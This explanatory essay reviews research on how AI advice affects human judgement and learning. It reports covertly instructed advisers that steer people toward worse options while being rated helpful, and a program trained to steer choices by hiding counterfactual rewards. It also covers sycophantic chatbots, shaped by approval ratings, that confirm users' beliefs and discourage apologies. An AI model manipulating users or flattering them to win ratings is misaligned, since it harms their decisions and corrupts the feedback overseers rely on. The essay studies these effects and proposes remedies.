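The agent in the analysts' study made an honest case for a reasonable option. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested advisers that pushed people towards bad ones. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises their experiment. The 233 participants rated their options in financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. For each decision, the researchers designed one best option and three worse ones, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription.

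Each person had a neutral adviser, one with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, or one with both that instruction and a set of established influence tactics. Compared with the neutral adviser, the two misleading ones multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 points in the emotional ones.

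Most people still called these advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8 per cent said so of the adviser with the hidden aim and 78.9 per cent of the one that also had influence tactics, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. So some people did notice something, particularly when the adviser had influence tactics. Others may have noticed and still called the adviser helpful, because an adviser can explain the options well while misleading people about which is best. But a company that relied on user ratings to find bad advisers would miss most of the damage.

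### Giving up "I don't know"

Sometimes the best decision is not to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice changes how often people decline to answer. Everyone saw the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

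The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Stronger models often got most of the questions right, and the experiments were not meant to measure AI accuracy. In the first four experiments, people with access to the model could ask for its answer to each question, while in the last one its answer appeared automatically.

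In some groups, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining to answer earned nothing. The other groups had no money at stake.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
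| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

*Shares of all six questions. The first two experiments report only how often people declined.*

With AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions but got fewer right. Without money at stake, the average person lost about one correct answer out of six by using the AI. Some people must have given up an answer they knew, or never looked for one because they asked the model first.

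Their confidence still went up. In the second experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. With no money at stake, the average was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether trust is sensible depends on what a person can know about the source. These participants had no particular reason to think the model was bad at film questions, and the procedure as described never showed them whether an answer was right. Someone who believes that chatbots get most trivia right should accept the model's answer over a vague memory, and should feel more confident afterwards. The experiments show that people trust an unfamiliar model a great deal, but not whether they would keep trusting it after seeing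 it fail.

The low rate of declining to answer also means less when no money is at stake, because a wrong guess costs nothing. When a right answer wins 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, it pays to answer only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake got 16 per cent right and 76 per cent wrong, so they lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

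In the third experiment, paying people for accuracy led them to get more questions right and to ask for the model's answer less often (4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 without payment). So at least some of them could have done better all along but made the effort only when they were paid.

Before three of the experiments, the researchers predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did. In the third experiment, money raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. But this conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. Proportionally, the rate rose by about a quarter without AI and roughly quadrupled with it. People with AI and money at stake still declined far less often than people with neither.

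People do not defer to every machine. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners judged the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equivalent rapid test did. The doctors could weigh the AI's diagnosis against their own experience, and they already knew and trusted the rapid test. If the AI was as informative as the test, they made too little use of good evidence.

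### Errors that stay after the machine has gone

Wrong advice does more harm if people learn from it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments in which people did a classification task presented as medical diagnosis. Some had recommendations from a systematically biased AI, and others worked alone. Those with the AI made mistakes that followed its recommendations, and they kept making the same kind of mistake when they continued without it.

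A later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, explains that the task was to sort images into two classes by clear visual criteria, which people could do well without help. The AI's errors were also noticeable. Participants were therefore able to correct the AI every time, much like the people who kept preferring a praised symbol even though their own results counted against it.

This is the advice experiment that comes closest to feedback. The AI named one of two classes, so a grade after each choice would have contained the same information. The participants also practised on a series of similar cases, as a student with a grading program would. Their errors continued after the recommendations stopped, so they must have learned either a wrong idea of what the disease looks like or a habit of responding to certain images in a certain way. A biased grader could plausibly teach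 the same error, but the experiments did not test one.

In the later paper, warning people that the AI could make mistakes reduced the bias they picked up. But a general warning doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong, so it could also make people doubt the correct ones.

A machine may be more biased than the people it learned from. Suppose people call faces with an ambiguous expression sad 55 per cent of the time. A program trained on their answers to give the most likely label could call every one of these faces sad. This would maximise its agreement with people if it couldn't distinguish the faces, but it would also turn a slight tendency into a fixed rule. If someone who works with the program then moves a fifth of the way towards its answers, her own rate of calling the faces sad rises from 55 to 64 per cent.

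Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report a series of experiments with 1,401 people. Interacting with a biased AI made people more biased in perceptual, emotional and social judgements, and the increase was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot think this is because AI systems tend to exaggerate the biases in human judgements and because people perceive an AI differently from another person. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

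### Does it help to judge first?

One proposed remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A randomised trial published in September 2026 tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a plan and a reason for it. One group wrote down a judgement before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Six of the 12 recommendations matched experts' choices, and the other six were misleading.

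When the recommendation was misleading, people who made their own judgement before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of giving the experts' plan and reason, compared with people who saw it first. For example, if people who saw it first were right 40 per cent of the time, those who judged first would be right 56 per cent of the time. Those who judged first were also much less likely to copy the misleading recommendation completely.

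When the recommendation was good, judging first didn't help. The odds of a right answer were 0.82 times what they were when people saw the recommendation first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It could also be real, because people who have committed to a wrong answer may be slower to accept a correction. If people who see good advice first are right 80 per cent of the time, this difference would lower the figure to about 77 per cent. Judging first would then improve accuracy overall only if more than about one recommendation in six was misleading. It therefore suits tasks where the machine is often wrong or where its errors are especially harmful.

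In the analysts' study, more than half of those who had already taken a position switched when the agent disagreed, which is another reason for caution. But they had taken their positions during a conversation, and nobody had asked them to write those positions down. People may defend a written judgement more firmly than a passing remark.

Graded feedback always leaves the first judgement to the person, but by the next choice the last grade is already a piece of advice.

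### Does it help to see the outcome?

People could also learn when to trust a machine if they found out whether its answers had been right. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that a program gets nine answers in ten right, and thinks that otherwise it gets only one in ten right. If its first two answers are wrong, she should be only about 19 per cent sure that she has the better program, because each error is nine times as likely from the worse one. The people who answered film questions would have needed to see very few results to lose their trust in the model.

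A systematic bias is harder to find in this way. If a program is right in nine cases out of ten but always wrong about one rare type of patient, most outcomes will make it seem reliable. A doctor will discover the problem only if she sees several patients of that type and notices what they have in common.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* examines whether telling people the right answers affected synergy in 74 earlier studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Synergy is how much better the combination does than the better of the two alone. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without telling them the right answers. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which people were told the right answers.

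| Conditions | Number of effects | Synergy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes shown | 272 | −0.17 |
| Outcomes shown | 98 | 0.12 |
| AI explanations, no outcomes shown | 148 | −0.31 |
| AI explanations, outcomes shown | 24 | 0.30 |

The evidence that showing people outcomes helps is weak, and neither of the first two figures differs clearly from zero. The evidence is stronger for systems that explained their recommendations. When people saw explanations but no outcomes, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. This may be because an explanation makes a recommendation more persuasive whether or not it is right, so people need another way to check it.

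These comparisons are between studies, and none of the 74 included an experiment that varied whether people saw outcomes. Researchers who show outcomes may also choose easier tasks or more suitable systems. The most encouraging figure comes from 24 effects in at most ten studies. In three studies that published case-by-case results, people came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

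Some decisions, like what mark to give an essay, have no outcome that could show whether they were right. The analysts could have waited years without learning whether yield per hectare was the right measure, because a good harvest doesn't show what the cooperative should have cared about.

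## What should a teaching machine be rewarded for?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance what help or feedback people would get. A program can also learn what to give by trial and error, but then it needs a reward. Its designers might reward it when people answer correctly, when people later manage without its help, when they pick the option a sponsor prefers, or when they say they like the program.

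Suppose a woman is learning to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. She practises with ten photographs on her phone, then goes into a forest with no signal and judges ten real mushrooms. At first she guesses and gets half right. If the program tells her after each answer whether she was right, her chance of being right rises by 4 percentage points each time. If it names the mushroom beforehand or praises whatever she answers, she learns nothing. The figures, including her ratings of the program, are invented.

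| What the program does | Right in practice, out of 10 | Right in the forest, out of 10 | Her rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the mushroom before she answers | 9.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Tells her afterwards whether she was right | 6.8 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Praises every answer | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

A program rewarded for the learner's correct answers in practice will learn to name the mushrooms. One rewarded for her results in the forest will learn to give verdicts, and one rewarded for the ratings she gives it will learn to praise her. When the designers combine the first two rewards and the program has to treat all the photographs alike, it will give verdicts only if her results in the forest count for more than about 40 per cent of the total.

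Making the program look further ahead doesn't solve this. As long as the program is there to name the next mushroom, her own skill raises its score only if she becomes better at naming mushrooms than it is.

But someone who wants to know whether tonight's mushrooms are safe, and doesn't want to learn to identify them, should have the program that names them. Designers can't choose the right reward without knowing what the user wants.

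The first two columns of the table can also differ in practice. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with 64 discs. Those with an AI assistant finished the assisted round with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without one. When everyone then played alone, the group that had used the assistant was ahead by only a quarter of a disc per game, which could easily be chance.

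### Rewarding accuracy or learning

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) trained programs on both of these rewards. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two exercise plans. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for instance, yoga and pilates were better than running and skipping. An AI system produced a recommendation for each case, but about a quarter of them were wrong. The program being trained controlled how much of the AI's help participants saw.

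It had four actions: show nothing, show an explanation without a recommendation, show both, or show both only if the person asked. An explanation might be that swimming suits people with osteoporosis because it is low-impact. None of these actions was a grade, so this is a study of advice.

The program's state combined five facts:

- whether the person enjoys thinking hard, according to a short questionnaire
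- which of four concepts decided the case (intensity, goal, safety or medical condition)
- whether the AI's recommendation was right
- whether the person had got at least about 60 per cent of earlier questions on that concept right
- how well the person had done on three questions at the start, without help

The concept has four possible values and each of the other facts has two, which makes 64 states.

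The reward was r = (1 − λ)p + λd, where p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if the person later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The weight λ sets how much learning counts. The accuracy reward, p, is *dense* because it arrives after every question, while the learning reward, d, is *sparse* and arrives only when there is a test.

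The researchers got round the delay by training the programs offline, which means on recorded data. They first gave 142 people randomly varied help. Since they already had everyone's later test answers, they could go back and credit each piece of help with the result that followed it. They then updated the Q-values repeatedly with

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available at the next question. The accuracy program had λ = 0 and γ = 0, so it cared only about the current answer. The learning program had λ = 1 and γ = 0.99.

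The accuracy program usually showed a recommendation and an explanation when the AI was right, and often showed nothing when the AI was wrong. The learning program often showed both to people who enjoy thinking hard, but tended to show other people only explanations, so that they had to work out the answer themselves.

Two experiments with new participants compared these programs with simpler ones, such as always showing a recommendation and an explanation.

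| Comparison | First experiment (316 people) | Second experiment (964 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy program against always recommending, on answers with help | Better | Better |
| Learning program against always recommending, on later answers without help | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Learning program against accuracy program, on later answers without help | Better only for people who don't enjoy thinking hard | No clear difference |

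So rewarding accuracy improved accuracy, but rewarding learning did not reliably improve learning.

In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard got 75 per cent right with the accuracy program, compared with 71 per cent for the AI alone. This is less impressive than it looks, because the program's state included whether the AI was right, which would not be known in real use. With only two plans to choose from, that information was enough to identify the correct answer, so the program could have got every question right by switching plans whenever the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues concede that this part of the design is unrealistic. A real program would have to rely on an estimate of its own uncertainty and would sometimes withhold good advice.

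They attribute the weak result for learning to a shortage of known methods for helping people learn, and maintain that the program found the best of the actions it had. The data can hardly support the second claim. With 64 states and four actions, the program had 256 Q-values to estimate, and the 142 people had given at most 852 unaided test answers after receiving help, so many of the differences it found between actions were probably noise.

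The learning program also lacked the obvious option of telling participants whether each answer was right. They apparently found out how they had done only at the end of the study, so they could not use that feedback to improve during it. Adding it as a fifth action would show whether the program had failed because of its reward or because none of its available actions were useful.

The study also found that when help was available on request, people who enjoy thinking hard asked for it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others. A program that waits for learners to ask will therefore mostly help those who already like to think.

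### A coach that steps back

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the learner's independence directly into the coach's reward. Their learners flew a simulated racing drone through a series of gates, seeing the course from the drone's own camera. The coach took over part of the steering:

command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

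Here λ is the coach's share of control. When λ is 0.75, a learner's command to turn at 20 degrees per second and an expert program's command to turn at 40 combine to turn the drone at 35.

The learner wants to fly well now and is happy to accept help. The coach's reward is the total reward the learner could expect to collect from this moment on if the coach stopped helping. Wang and colleagues call this the value of independence. It is the ordinary value, as defined at the start, of a policy in which the learner flies alone.

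Calculating independence at every moment would take too long, so Wang and colleagues trained the coach on a substitute, the change in the learner's skill from one moment to the next. Without discounting, these changes add up to the total skill gained, for the same reason that potential-based points cancel, so the coach can't earn more reward by letting a skill lapse and then restoring it. They prove that a coach that does better on this substitute also does better on independence, provided more skilled learners fly better alone.

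The researchers trained the coach on simulated learners. A simulated beginner steered almost at random, and a skilled learner usually chose the expert's move. The researchers also set the probability that a learner's skill would rise after a success or a failure. Successes helped beginners most, while failures were more helpful to learners who were already skilled.

With real people, the coach had to estimate skill from behaviour. It kept a separate estimate for each gate and raised that estimate when the learner passed the gate quickly. Beginners got more help than skilled pilots, and the amount of help changed sharply near the gates, where a mistake causes a crash. After a failure, the program put the learner back one gate before the failed section to retry it with guidance.

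This is sensible coaching, but the coach learned it in a simulation rather than from evidence that it works on real people. The simulation assumed that skilled learners gain more from failure, so training favoured letting them fail.

In the experiment, 33 people were divided equally between this coach and two others. The second coach reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and the third intervened as little as it could while keeping the flight safe and on course. Each person flew two laps alone, trained for about 40 minutes and then flew two more laps alone.

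| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the learner's skill | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Minimal intervention | 6.2% | 1.1 |

Wang and colleagues describe these as significant gains over the other coaches, but the p-values for the direct comparisons ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. The new coach's group improved significantly on both measures, and the other groups did not. That doesn't establish a difference between the coaches, because one result can fall just inside the usual significance threshold and another just outside. With 11 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

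Nobody practised for 40 minutes without a coach, either, so some or all of the improvement might have come from practice. Since the test followed immediately, we don't know how well people would have flown a week later. The result is promising enough to justify a larger experiment with a group that practises alone.

### Rewarding a machine for steering people

The drone coach needed a model of how people learn. A program can also use such a model to make people prefer a particular option.

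Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program to steer people's choices. Each person chose 100 times between a left and a right square, and after each choice saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the program assigned a reward to one, both or neither of the squares, and it had to give each square exactly 25 rewards in total. The program was itself rewarded whenever the person chose the target square, which the researchers had picked.

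It learned in two stages:

1. A neural network learned to predict people's choices from data on 484 earlier players who had faced no such program.
2. The steering program played against this simulated person many thousands of times and learned which placement of rewards produced the most target choices.

It then played 157 real people, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

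Simulations show how the program did this. It put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If someone has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the left square, a reward on the right will go unseen nine times out of ten, so the program could use up most of the other square's rewards this way. When someone strayed from the target, the program briefly put more rewards on the target to bring them back.

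The program did all this while correctly reporting, with each face, whether the chosen square had given a reward, so checking the feedback for errors would have found none. A tutoring program could similarly give accurate grades but choose exercises so that a student succeeds mostly in the subject the company wants to sell. At least in this task, a simple protection would be to show people whether the other square would have given a reward, because the program relied on hiding this.

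Dezfouli and colleagues also used the same method to pursue a fairer outcome. In a ten-round trust game, a person received 20 units per round and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the program, which chose how much to return. They trained one version of the program to earn as much as possible for itself, and another to keep the two players' total earnings equal, by penalising the second version at the end of the game for any gap.

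Both versions began by returning a lot to people who had invested little, which encouraged them to invest more. The selfish version then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version adjusted its repayments to the size of the investment. If someone invested 10 units, it received 30 and gave back about a third, so both players ended the round with about 20. The selfish version earned significantly more, while the fair one left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings. Both versions learned from the same data on people, and the researchers mainly changed the reward.

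Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had devised the task with the two squares for a competition, which they announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The competition would test whether mathematical models of learning steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. One such rule is to put all the target's rewards at the start, because first impressions last. In their simulations, an artificial learner given this schedule chose the target 55 per cent of the time. A fixed schedule designed with the correct model of the learner raised this to 64 per cent, and one that also adapted to each choice raised it to 70 per cent. When the model was wrong, the fixed and adaptive schedules achieved only 53 and 52 per cent. A machine with the wrong model of how people learn can therefore be poor at steering them, and presumably at teaching them too.

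The results of the competition are harder to interpret because reports of them seem to conflict. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that designing with mathematical models was the most successful approach, and Technion UK (2025) reports that the best schedule came from a model called CATIE. But an entrant's account, *Behind RaCaS*, reports that a program based on a psychological hunch beat every other entry, fixed or adaptive, with 69.8 per cent. The claim that models did best may be compatible with this if it refers only to schedules fixed in advance, for which the entrant reports a best result of about 64 per cent.

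The entrants, Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, got the hunch from watching colleagues try the task, who kept saying they had figured out the logic. So they made the target option give rewards in a regular pattern, with gaps that grew as the person stuck with it. If the person switched, the pattern became less predictable for a while. According to Boing Boing's *Your monkey brain loves patterns more than actual rewards* (2025), people preferred the patterned option even though it put them at a relative disadvantage.

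The entrants think people enjoy the feeling of understanding and control, though they acknowledge that they haven't yet separated this from ordinary learning through rewards. If they are right, a program that learns to hold attention could learn to give people that feeling whether or not they understand anything.

### What does rewarding approval do?

Companies often train chatbots partly on people's ratings. People compare replies, a program learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the chatbot's reward depends on that prediction. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*, which includes flattering people, confirming what they already believe, and withholding useful criticism.

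A rating can reflect only what the person can judge when giving it. The mushroom learner enjoys praise, but she can't tell whether she deserves it until she has to identify mushrooms in the forest.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people prefer the help that works. They had 126 people answer 300 multi-step questions using plans written by language models, and collected 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans. People's preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped them.

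A smaller study of software testing found a similar gap. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared general-purpose AI with TestCompass, a tutor that recommends what to test but leaves people to write the tests themselves. Participants rated the general-purpose AI as more helpful, but the tests they produced with it did not cover significantly more of the requirements. The study lasted one session and did not measure whether participants could test better on their own afterwards, so it doesn't show that TestCompass taught them more.

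Approval and learning sometimes go together, but not always. People rated the drone coach more highly than its rivals, and their flying improved more with it. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, people who don't enjoy thinking hard learned more when they enjoyed the task more. In the second, people who do enjoy thinking hard believed they had learned more with the accuracy program than with the learning program, but tests showed no such difference. A developer relying only on these people's opinions would have concluded that the accuracy program taught better.

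### Advice on a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how flattery affects decisions about other people. The researchers first tested 11 language models, which approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes one in which participants read about a conflict and an AI's reply to it, and imagined themselves as the person asking. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) reports that in another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more impartial one.

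After talking to the sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also rated that model as more trustworthy and were keener to use it again. Fortune (2026) reports that people rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies as about equally objective. They evidently don't recognise flattery well enough to rate it lower, so a program that learns from their ratings will keep producing it.

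Refusing to apologise isn't always a mistake, and some of these people had probably been treated badly. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did. They also compared two AI models with each other, so part of the difference may have come from the impartial model persuading people to apologise.

But the sycophantic model was built to take the user's side. It would have supported the other person just as readily if they had been the user, so its support was no evidence of who was right. Anyone who became more certain because of it was making a mistake, even if they were right about the quarrel.

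### Flattery without compliments

A machine can confirm people's beliefs without praising them or saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

They used a well-known puzzle in which people try to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers. The first example is 2-4-6, and the real rule is that all three numbers are even. Many people guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up in twos.

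Suppose people think these two rules are equally likely, so half tell a chatbot the broad rule and half the narrow one. Suppose also that one in 100 random even sequences goes up in twos. If the chatbot ignores their answers and shows each person a random even sequence, 99 per cent will see an example that rules out the narrow rule.

Now suppose the chatbot picks an example that fits whatever rule the person named. Those who named the narrow rule see another sequence going up in twos, perhaps 8-10-12. This is 100 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so they become 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer. Almost everyone who named the broad rule sees a sequence that breaks the narrow one and becomes sure of the right answer. Nearly everyone is now certain, but the average belief in each rule is still exactly 50 per cent, so the group as a whole is no closer to the truth.

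Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first example and d₁ the chatbot's example. If people name rules in proportion to how likely they think they are, and the chatbot picks d₁ to fit the rule named, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the average belief after the chatbot's example, and the right side is the belief before it. Across the group, the examples turn up exactly as often as people expected, so they give no information about the real rule. The proof assumes that people don't realise the chatbot is choosing examples to fit their guesses. Someone who knew this would give no weight to another matching example.

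The researchers then gave the puzzle to 557 people, who discussed it with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, each person saw a sequence, named a rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
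| No instruction, but told to be enthusiastic | 11.8% | – |
| To fit the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

*The paper gives no average change in confidence for the enthusiastic version.*

People who used the chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and most of those who failed knew that they hadn't found it. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, which may make its result look better than it should. But even if a fifth of the group had left without finding the rule, about 24 per cent would have succeeded.

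People who used the enthusiastic version, which told them how clever they were, did no worse than people who used the ordinary chatbot. In this task, the harm seems to have come from the choice of examples and not from compliments, so removing the praise would not fix the problem.

Contradicting people's guesses also worked less well than ignoring them. To contradict "goes up in twos", the chatbot might show 2-8-14, which still rises in equal steps, so someone could move from one wrong rule to a slightly broader one. Rewarding a chatbot for disagreeing with users would be no better founded than rewarding it for agreeing with them, because in both cases the evidence users see depends on their guess.

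The experiment doesn't show that training on approval caused the chatbot's behaviour. Batista and Griffiths list it as one possible cause, but the chatbot may also have taken a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

### Asking for the rating later

An assistant can be supportive and still criticise, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out, so designers don't have to choose between kindness and accuracy. But if ratings don't distinguish useful support from flattery, rewarding a program for high ratings won't teach it the difference.

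One remedy is to ask people for the rating after they have seen how things turned out. The mushroom learner, for example, would probably rate the praising program very differently after a trip to the forest. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared experiments in which people talked with assistants of differing helpfulness. The assistant's record affected people more when they received feedback after each conversation.

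A delayed rating is a sparse reward, like the test answers in Buçinca and colleagues' study. Many users will never give one, and those who do may credit the program with something that had another cause. To learn from delayed ratings, a program would need many more users than it would to learn from a quick thumbs-up at the end of a chat, which is probably why developers rely on the thumbs-up.

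## What happens when the learner is also training the machine?

A thumbs-up at the end of a chat helps train the program that may advise the same person next week. People who learn from a machine can therefore also be training it, and each side's evaluations can move towards the other's.

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning studies how the machine learns from the person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes it as ordinary reinforcement learning in which a human trainer's positive and negative signals replace the programmed reward. The trainer doesn't need to be good at the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach who can't perform as well as the athlete but still gives useful feedback.

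### Is a rating a reward or a comment?

A machine could treat people's ratings as rewards and try to collect as many as possible. This can fail in the same way as the bicycle's reward. A robot praised only for steps towards a door can keep earning praise by going back and forth for ever.

In TAMER, the framework that Gupta and colleagues borrowed to model human learners, a program learns to predict the rating a person would give each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The program doesn't plan ahead, because the trainer's ratings are assumed to reflect long-run consequences already, much as a Q-value does.

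TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same rating, whatever the machine did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. In the first two rounds, each person saw either a bad dog that walked through the green squares, an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, or a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared people's ratings of the dog's first step in that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

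The ratings depended on what the dog had done earlier. This led MacGlashan and colleagues to develop COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats a rating as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q and V both assume that the machine keeps behaving as it does now, so the advantage measures how much better the action is than the machine's usual behaviour. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The table compares the detour's advantage in this invented example with the ratings people actually gave.

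| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour (invented values) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +6 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | −4 | −10.8 |

People's ratings have the same sign as the advantage for the bad dog and the good dog. But a dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, and people gave it a clearly negative rating. The researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance, so it ignored two rounds of feedback, which may have annoyed people. The experiment shows that ratings depend on the machine's history, but it doesn't show that people rate by the advantage formula.

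One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration with TAMER, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour. The robot then moved off. If it predicted a rating of 10 for staying and 8 for moving, a single reward of 1 could pull the first prediction down to 5.5, so mild praise worked as a punishment. With COACH, any positive rating makes the action more likely.

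In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges to a solution with all three.

### What current systems assume about people

Current systems often learn from comparisons, as chatbots do, and robotics researchers also use ratings, corrections and demonstrations. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that robots generally train in simulation before real people refine their behaviour.

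A program that learns from comparisons needs a rule that connects what people choose to what they value. The usual rule adds up the rewards in each option:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Here R_A and R_B are the total rewards in the two options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) compare this rule with one based on *regret*, the long-run reward a person loses through poor decisions. The regret for each action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a). The optimal points in the flight game are based on the same quantity with the sign reversed.

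The translator's first two weeks show how the rules can make different predictions. In plan A she works both weeks and earns 400 euros. In plan B she takes the course and then works, which earns 350 euros. Plan A has the higher total, but its regret is 200 euros, while plan B's is zero. If we count in hundreds of euros, the first rule predicts that people will prefer A about 62 per cent of the time, and the regret rule predicts that they will prefer B about 88 per cent of the time.

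If people judge by regret but the program is built to assume they add up rewards, it will treat their preference for B as evidence that the course itself is pleasant or well paid. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that regret described people's preferences better than added-up rewards did. The problem mostly disappears when people rate single replies from a chatbot, because there is no sequence of decisions to judge.

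### Changing the people to fit the program

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to fit people to the rule, whereas researchers usually do the reverse. Their participants learned the scoring system of a delivery game, in which a vehicle moves around a grid, and then compared pairs of routes.

| What the researchers changed | Did people follow the intended rule more closely? |
|---|---|
| Displayed each route's total reward or its regret | Yes, for both rules |
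| Taught people to calculate one of these numbers | Yes, for both rules |
| Taught the calculation in one game and collected preferences in another | Yes for total reward, no for regret |
| Changed only the wording of the question | Only for some rules and settings |

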